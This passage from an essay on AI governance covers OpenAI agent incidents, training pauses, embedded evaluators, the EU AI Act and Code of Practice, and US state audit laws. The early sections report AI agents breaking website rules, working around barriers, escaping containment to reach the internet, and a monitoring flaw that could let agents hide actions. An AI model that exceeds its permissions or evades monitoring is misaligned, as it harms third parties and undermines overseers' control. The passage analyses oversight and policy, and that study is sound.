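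These incidents did little apparent damage and fall far below any threshold for catastrophe, but they are useful evidence about who can detect such behaviour. Transluce, a research laboratory, had already found uncontrolled agent activity on the websites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and of five states. Some of it broke the sites' explicit rules, and some cannot be traced to OpenAI with certainty.

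A website's operator can see that an automated visitor has broken its rules but may not know who sent it, and each developer can search only its own records. Some incidents could therefore remain untraced even if every developer investigated its own agents carefully. This supports the holist on detection at least, because someone has to be able to compare records from several companies. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Organisations whose own monitoring had missed the activity would have depended on OpenAI to find it and tell them.

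Involving more institutions also creates more places where a test can go wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described incidents involving the testing contractor Irregular and Britain's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach. When an outside body runs a dangerous test, the people whom an escaped agent might harm depend on that body's containment as well as the developer's, and they have the same claim to protection whoever runs the test. A developer that hires a contractor should therefore check that the contractor's test environment is secure, and a regime that relies on outside evaluators needs someone to inspect the evaluators' test environments.

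### How long the pauses lasted

Before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it had restricted a model built for long tasks. In a July post, OpenAI said that earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier, while this one often kept looking for a way around it. The company restored limited internal access after adding monitoring that could interrupt the model's work. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new controls caught far more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor.

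The pauses after the Hugging Face breach were much broader. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explained that OpenAI was responding both to the breach and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

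In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training again. This time it also stopped using its most capable models internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

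| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Research in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | From July, with many projects still paused in mid-August | Reviewed each project separately |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Strengthened isolation and extended monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Ran smaller training runs and evaluations |
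| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Had agents attempt to escape and repaired the flaws they found |

Anthropic also voluntarily halted some of its evaluations and training environments that year, and OpenAI shelved a planned release. Developers can clearly hold back without a regulator, even at some expense. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and Help Net Security reported that the wider monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. A company that says it can do nothing until the law requires it would have to explain how its situation differs from OpenAI's.

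The pauses provide much less evidence on whether a careful company will lose its place to careless ones. Eleven days or two weeks is a short time in which to lose customers or researchers, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the August pause with a competitor's speed in its headline, but a competitor that moves quickly during another company's pause may have planned to do so anyway. Testing Anthropic's prediction would require a pause long enough to affect what customers can buy, and evidence that rivals became more dangerous because of the pause.

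OpenAI also decided when each pause could end, in August and in October, without needing any outsider to agree that its systems were ready. Its August judgement looks too optimistic in hindsight, because another model reached the internet in September, soon after the largest run restarted. But that model gained only limited access and OpenAI contained the incident, so the August work may still have prevented something worse.

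The public also learned late that the September pause was over. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Such a delay would be a serious problem if rival companies were relying on each other to pause, as in an assurance game, because none could be sure the others were still paused.

### Asking governments for a brake

One week after OpenAI acknowledged the breach, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the letter's request that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200, and Fortune (2026) listed among them Anthropic's chief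 executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter argued that no company or country can slow development alone. It did not ask anyone to pause. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company expected that the world might "at some point in the future" have to slow the rate of progress, and offered to contribute to work led by the American government.

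Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down by itself. A company that stops for two weeks to repair its own test environment makes the people its agents might attack safer, whatever other companies do. Such a pause is part of a developer's duty to keep its own risk low. But one company can't set the pace of the whole field by pausing. That requires cooperation, so OpenAI's announcement doesn't refute the signatories.

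Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The letter fits an assurance game at least as well, because its signatories seem willing to go slowly if others do. Signatures from senior people at competing companies could make each company more confident that the others would slow down too. But signing requires very little, and an executive who wants rivals to slow down may still want to get ahead of them. An agreement would therefore need a way to check what each company is doing, which the letter asked governments to help develop.

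In a September 2026 essay, Amodei separated commitments that a company can keep alone from those that depend on others. He offered to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, whether or not competitors did the same. A slower pace, however, would depend on the rest of the industry and on governments. That condition fits Anthropic's decision in February to drop its earlier promise to stop. The essay also goes further than the letter in one respect, since the letter asked for government help while Amodei offered something a company can do immediately. He had reason not to wait for legislators, because he considered political institutions slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay from June, had compared them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

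### What embedded evaluators can do

An experiment at OpenAI had already shown that the value of such an offer depends on its terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside the company to examine how it monitored its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on computers OpenAI provided, which never left the building.

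The evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI's staff had been relying on this monitoring system and were extending it during the review. The finding applies to the version that existed on 21 July, so it does not show that the monitoring was still inadequate when training restarted. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

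On 22 October, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what it had removed. In the Hugging Face investigation, they could at least tell readers whether something important was missing. OpenAI had ended both of its training pauses by the time the summary appeared. Rosenbacke and colleagues observed that outsiders at most laboratories have no power to stop anything. In this experiment, the evaluators could not publish freely either.

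Some secrecy is reasonable. A detailed description of a weakness can help an attacker, and CNA noted that companies fear losing proprietary information to rivals through evaluators. That fear also makes Amodei's offer more dependent on competitors than it first appears, since a company that admits outsiders takes a risk that its rivals avoid if they refuse. But an evaluator could tell the public whether the repairs work, or whether training should restart, without revealing technical details such as how to defeat the monitors.

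Official inquiries in the United States, by the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection agency) and in the Senate, have legal authority. The commission and Senate committees can compel a company to produce documents and can ask questions that the company would rather leave out, such as why the warnings in May and June did not stop the tests. But investigators would need more than legal power to answer those questions. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to study, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A public investigator would need comparable computing power, staff who can tell when such an analysis is wrong, and much longer than six days.

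## Regulators: the European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The outside researchers who studied OpenAI's agents needed the company's permission. In the European Union, the AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to account to the AI Office for those models' risks, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the Union's executive. The Act makes it much harder for a company to keep its models' risks secret or to drop its safety promises, but the company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

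### How a framework became a way to obey the law

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that is specific to highly capable models and could significantly affect the Union's market, for instance by harming public health, safety or security (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

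Under Article 55, a provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market) has four further duties if its model is in this group. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level"; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack. The article doesn't mention safety frameworks, but Recital 114, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, comes closer by giving risk-management policies as an example of what a provider might adopt.

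The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which commits each signatory to a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework". If a company signs, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the Code. A company that does not sign need not write a framework, but it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

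In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* quoted the company's complaint that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Seven of them had signed the safety chapter, and the other five were Meta, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and G42. Mistral AI, which had no framework in METR's index, has now committed to writing one for any model with systemic risk.

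According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw from the Code of Practice at any time. It would still be bound by the Act, which is the main advantage over a purely voluntary framework. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy, but companies cannot change the requirements of Article 55 themselves.

### From the first draft to the day of release

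A signatory that plans to release a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, for example, must complete its framework at least two weeks before the release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework. The framework must set out risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do, and the safeguards required at each tier. The company must also estimate in the framework when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

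The company then identifies the model's risks. It must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it describes how harm could happen, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could.

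Next the company compares the results with its tiers, allows a safety margin for error and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must hold back or restrict the model, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also protect the model's weights against the attackers it expects. These include criminals comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Such criminals are much weaker than the state-backed hackers that worried Anthropic.

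A company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases a model, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's behaviour in each relevant test, so that officials don't have to rely on the company's summary alone. The AI Office may accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to begin selling the model.

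### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The European Commission's Code lets each company set its own limit on acceptable risk. Signatories must "describe and justify" how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, but the Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes that states set the limit instead.

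The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods can rule out a careless test or an outdated way of estimating risk, but a company can measure a danger with the best available methods and still accept too much risk. Companies must also disclose in their frameworks "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead. A company could meet this requirement by answering that outsiders have no influence.

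This only partly meets the test of whether the limit was set by someone entitled to set it. European legislators chose to make companies answerable for these risks, which gives the arrangement more authority than one the companies invented themselves. But the legislators left the companies to decide the limit. Similarly, a parliament that told factories to keep their pollution "acceptable" and let each factory define the word would not have decided how much pollution people should breathe.

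The Code restores part of what Anthropic removed from its own policy in February 2026. As a signatory, Anthropic has agreed to develop, sell or use a model "only" if it has found the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must therefore justify its own decisions about the risk of novel biological weapons, not just recommend a standard to the industry. Anthropic still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but it can't use its competitors' carelessness as a reason not to apply them.

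### What outsiders can check, and what they can do about it

The European rules add most to outside checking. A signatory must have qualified, independent evaluators test its model unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed as safe. The company is also exempt if it searches early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, but it must then count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

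After release, the company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. The evaluators embedded at OpenAI had no comparable right, though they were examining the company's internal systems rather than a product.

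The rules would have helped less with the Hugging Face breach. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. OpenAI's real failure was missing the earlier warnings, and the deadline does little about that because it starts only once the company knows or suspects its model's involvement. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the Act excludes models that companies use for research before putting them on the market. The research model behind most of the damage may therefore have been outside the law, just as it fell into a gap in OpenAI's own framework.

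The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can now demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

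The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the highest fine would be €600 million. If that company expected to lose €1 billion by delaying a release, the fine alone might not persuade it to wait. An order to withdraw the model is harder to treat as a business expense, because the company can't pay to keep selling. With these powers, the Commission can impose the outside penalty needed to resolve a prisoner's dilemma, at least among companies that want European customers. It has held them for only a few months, so it is not yet clear how firmly it will use them against a company that disputes its judgement.

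These rules do much less for victims. Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved only after the company has taken steps "to rectify the harm, if possible". But it requires no insurance or compensation fund, and fines don't go to the people who were hurt.

### Whether a provider may point to its rivals

Unlike OpenAI's framework, the Code has no general clause that lets a company reduce its safeguards because of a competitor. A signatory must judge the risks "stemming from the model", which most naturally means the model's own risks, regardless of what else is on the market. In the earlier example of five AI systems that might each help a criminal, each provider would then report the full 50% chance that its system helps, not the small amount it adds to the risk from the other four.

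A provider may still study rivals' capabilities when it gathers evidence about risk. It may also use another company's model as a safety benchmark, but only if it knows that model in detail, including its weights, and has no good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for security is more permissive. Under the Code, a signatory need not protect a model against theft if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. The reasoning is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. But the exception applies even if releasing that free model was reckless. One company that publishes a dangerous model can therefore end the security duty for every weaker model, although the other safety duties remain.

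The definitions leave more room for argument. The Code describes the risk from weapons partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", without specifying a baseline. A provider could argue that its rivals' models had already lowered the barriers and its own hardly lowered them further. A systemic risk must also be specific to capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. As those models improve, an older one could fall outside the definition without becoming any safer, though the presumption based on the amount of computation used in training partly guards against this. The AI Office could close both gaps by requiring a fixed baseline from before such models existed, like the one OpenAI already uses for biological and chemical threats.

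### The company that makes the model and the company that adapts it

Many people use general-purpose models only through products that other companies have built on them, such as medical assistants or customer service programs, so the law has to divide responsibility between the model's developer and the company that built the product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that developers must give technical documentation to the AI Office and to the companies that build on their models.

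The maker of a general-purpose model and a company that builds a product with it can each see dangers that the other may miss. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, pointed out that safety engineers traditionally judge a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its strength because it may touch frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot before workers repair it. The model's maker can't foresee every such setting, but a fault in its model can cause many products to fail in the same way. Of the two companies, only the maker can stop a thief from copying the model's weights from its servers.

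When one company makes an AI model and another adapts it for customers, a safety rule for only one of them can make the product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* with a game between the first company, called the generalist, and the second, called the specialist. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies agree how to share the revenue, the generalist chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist then either improves the model's safety or withdraws. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

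In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they share the revenue equally. If *g* is the generalist's contribution and *s* is the final level, their profits are:

- generalist: 0.5*s* − *g*²
- specialist: 0.5*s* − (*s* − *g*)²

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost the company more than it brought in. The product's total safety is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

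Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly less than the product reached before. The generalist can add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist, which still makes a tiny profit. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while safety falls to 0.49. The table shows the results of the same formulas for other rules.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
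|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

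With an equal split, the rule lowers safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the generalist earns more by continuing as before. A minimum of 0.50 or more cannot reduce safety so long as both companies stay in business. Laufer and colleagues also analysed the 0.49 rule when the companies negotiate the revenue split after learning of it. The generalist then takes about 88% of the revenue and adds 0.245 to safety, but the product still ends at 0.49. They proved that in this simple version, whenever both companies get a fixed share of the revenue, some weak rule for the specialist lowers safety.

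When rules apply to both companies, each earns more than it would without regulation. Each wanted the other to invest more in safety but couldn't rely on a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise reliable. In this example, a strict rule for the specialist alone would produce an equally safe product, but the specialist would only break even while the generalist took all the profit.

### What backfiring shows about a single company's duty

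When a rule requires the specialist to reach 0.38, it adds more safety than before, but its customers end up with a less safe product. Someone who checked only whether the specialist complied would conclude that the rule was working. Legislators therefore can't judge a duty on one company without considering how others will respond, which supports the holist's view of how laws should be designed.

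It doesn't follow that the specialist did anything wrong or should have done less. The companies in the game care only about profit, so the generalist cuts its contribution as soon as doing so is more profitable. A defender of the disaggregated position can say that the generalist had its own duty to make the model safe. If it had kept adding 0.25, the product would have stayed at 0.50 and the rule would have done no harm.

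The holist can ask why the generalist owes exactly 0.25. Customers care about the safety of the finished product, so if a specialist could be relied on to supply all of that safety, a smaller contribution from the generalist might be enough. How much each company owes would then depend partly on how they divide the work. This argument is weaker for catastrophic risk, because one company's safety work can't always replace another's. A company that builds a travel app on a model can't stop criminals from asking the original model for help with a weapon, however careful it is with its own customers.

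The game also assumes that revenue rises with safety, as if customers noticed every danger and paid to avoid it, but much of the harm from a biological attack would fall on people who never bought the product. The two companies are partners, so the result doesn't predict how rival developers would respond to a rule for only one of them. Still, the result gives some support to the European decision not to rely only on the companies that adapt models. However, the regulator chooses the generalist's minimum in the game, whereas the Code lets the model maker propose its own.

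### Whether the Act is itself disaggregated

The Act imposes its duties on each provider separately, and providers decide whether risk is acceptable one model at a time. A critic of holism could conclude that EU law has adopted the view that developers' safety commitments should be judged alone.

But a holist can accept that any law has to address someone who can act. Several of the duties still do not make sense by themselves. A duty to submit reports needs an office to read them, and a duty to obtain outside evaluation needs competent evaluators. Some duties also depend on what happens at other companies. A provider has to update its Model Report if a similar model elsewhere causes a serious incident that casts doubt on the provider's assessment. When identifying risks, it must also consider relevant information from the AI Office. The developer in the opening case could do little of this,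 however conscientious it was.

The critic is right about the combined risk, because the Code sets no joint limit for all providers. The AI Office is better placed than any company to notice the problem, because it receives reports from all the signatories. But if one company expresses a risk as a probability and another calls it "moderate", the Office cannot add the two together.

The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and the Commission could ask for comparable figures during a review. Even then, the Code has no rule for which provider should reduce its risk if the total were too high.

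## Auditors: laws in California, Illinois and New York

European law makes developers explain their risk decisions to a public office. California, Illinois and New York now require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Illinois will also make them hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they do. An audit can provide an independent check, but a poor one may add little to the company's own account.

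### What the three states require

The state laws cover almost the same companies. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. European law presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that much computation. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Alaga and colleagues used a much higher threshold of 10,000 deaths.

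California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law does not require the developer to hire an auditor.

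In September 2026 California passed two further laws, both on AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the legislature's summary, the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits that the law covers, and an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. The companion law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to start work by January 2028 on selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law's summary includes a requirement that developers hire an auditor.

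New York came close to requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a statute that would require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit and publish a report on it. But the governor had negotiated changes with legislators, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the earlier text entirely. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the final signature to 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that neither New York nor California kept an audit requirement. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

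Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to make them pay for an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits begin in 2028.

| Law | Who checks the developer | Against what | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | State officials | The law and the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
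| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors, if a developer hires one | Depends on the audit | An auditor can lose its registration |
| New York, RAISE Act | State officials | The law and the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | State officials and an annual auditor | The law and the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |

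On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor might anger the president but would not be fined for breaking the accord.

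### Inside an Illinois audit

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models, but the Act doesn't create a licence or official list of qualified firms.

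The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including the full versions of documents the company published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the company can require the auditor to read the documents on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law. The report must explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe the methods used.

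The company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but must describe the kind of material removed and explain why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. Any full copy they receive is confidential under the Act, but the company does not have to provide one. Officials may therefore know that a passage is missing and read the company's reason, but be unable to judge whether that reason is good.

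Audits take place once a year, so a model released in February might not be audited until December. The auditor cannot delay a release, and a critical report carries no penalty of its own, although the attorney general can sue over the violations it reveals. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour, so it may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine. In Europe, a company of that size could be fined €600 million.

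The Illinois and New York laws exclude risks from information that anyone could already find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the only other source is a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model of the kind these companies build. A developer therefore can't use this exception to discount dangerous advice just because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. The companies' frameworks often leave this question open. The two laws' answer fits the disaggregated position.

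The companies also influenced the audit rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Ferretti would want a company to give lawmakers this kind of help, but that help gives the company some say in how strict its own audit will be.

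### Private regulators in competition

Illinois uses private firms to check compliance with its law. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, proposes giving private organisations a larger role through "regulatory markets". The government would decide which outcomes it wants, such as a low enough risk of biological attack, and license private organisations to verify them. These organisations would compete to develop the best verification methods, and developers would have to buy their services.

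In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman identify two problems that this arrangement should solve. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write workable tests, and companies have no public mandate to choose which risks everyone else must accept. The verifiers therefore design and run the tests, and the government can withdraw a licence if a verifier loses its independence or its methods become outdated.

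Their main precedent comes from finance, where a private body called FINRA supervises thousands of American brokerage firms and a public commission supervises FINRA. They argued that private bodies have coordinated technical matters well, from railway time zones to internet addresses, but soon reached their limits without public authority behind them. If they are right, hiring a verifier would not solve the problem for the careful developer in the opening case, because without a government, nobody has set the outcome the verifier should check, and nobody can punish the verifier for careless work.

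In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version. A developer could submit to a government-authorised private body, which would certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the developer would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits for harm) when customers misuse its models. The government could authorise several such bodies so that their standards and methods would compete.

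Ball wanted these bodies to oversee whole companies because models change almost weekly and a rule tied to one kind of model soon becomes outdated. An overseer of the whole company would also look at models used only internally, and one such model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

An early version of SB 813 followed a similar plan. In a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption long before they passed the bill. Ohio legislators have proposed a similar presumption, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

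Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, criticised the exchange in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch. A developer has a reason to seek certification only if it fears lawsuits, and Leicht doubted that the prospect of years of litigation would restrain people who believe their next model will transform the world. A private certifier also has no legal power to stop a reckless release. Leicht worried that governments would let their own expertise decline once somebody else did the work. He accepted private oversight only alongside a serious effort to build the state's own capacity.

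### Developers that choose their own referees

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the organisation that judges it. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to be lenient with their clients. The institute prefers mandatory insurance, which would put the insurer's own money at stake. Leicht compared the verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis.

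Hadfield and Freedman's proposal predates the institute's essay but contains a partial answer to it, because a verifier that favours its clients can lose its licence. Suppose an auditor's business is worth $20 million, including $2 million from a client that will leave if the auditor criticises it. A strict auditor keeps $18 million, while a lenient one keeps the full $20 million unless the state discovers the leniency and revokes its licence, which leaves it with nothing. If the auditor cares only about money, it will be strict when the chance of discovery is above 10%.

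But auditors of frontier AI have few potential clients. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) put the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. If one of them accounts for half of the auditor's business, strictness costs the auditor $10 million, and the chance of discovery has to be above 50% to deter leniency. The state would have to repeat much of the auditor's work to discover leniency that often, and this requires the expertise it hoped the auditor would provide.

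Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove this incentive, because the developer can still hire a friendlier firm the next year. California's employment rules also became weaker as AB 1405 went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the final summary in CalMatters, they may not seek or accept such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at the company the following month might find it hard to write a damaging report. A broader ban on interests that impair an auditor's independence may cover some of these cases.

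A better remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts with government examiners alone because there is no healthy market of verifiers yet. In the next phase, the developer picks one accredited verifier for each type of risk, and the government examines the developer as well. If the market matures, the government assigns a second verifier to replace its own examination, but it still conducts a share of all examinations to judge the quality of the private ones.

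An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that such rules matter. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with one in which auditors were assigned at random, were paid a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others would recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new rules made the reports more truthful, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the result can't be credited to random assignment alone. Pollution is also much easier to recheck than the chance that an AI model will help cause a disaster.

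### How much a second check adds

Suppose a developer's framework misses 10 of every 100 dangerous releases. An auditor that runs its own tests catches 8 of those 10. An auditor that relies on the developer's evidence catches only 2, because whatever misled the developer usually misleads the auditor too. Both auditors could be financially independent of the developer, so the Illinois rules on fees and ownership do not address this difference in where they get their evidence. The Illinois Act gives auditors the right to see the developer's material but does not require them to test a model.

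Approval from the auditor with its own tests should also reassure people more than approval from the other auditor. Suppose the 100 dangerous releases are among 1,000 that the developer considers, and nobody stops a safe one by mistake. The framework blocks 90 of the dangerous ones, which leaves 910 releases, 10 of them dangerous. Someone who knows only that a model passed the framework should put the chance that it is dangerous at 1.1%. Approval from the auditor with its own tests lowers this to 0.2%, and approval from the other lowers it only to 0.9%.

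A weak auditor can do harm if the developer relies on it. If the developer's staff become less careful because they expect the auditor to find their mistakes, the framework might miss 15 dangerous releases instead of 10. An auditor that catches a fifth of them would let 12 through, more than the 10 that got through without an auditor. The better auditor, which catches four fifths, would let 3 through. The weak auditor makes things worse if the framework misses more than 12.5 releases, while the better one does so only if it misses more than 50.

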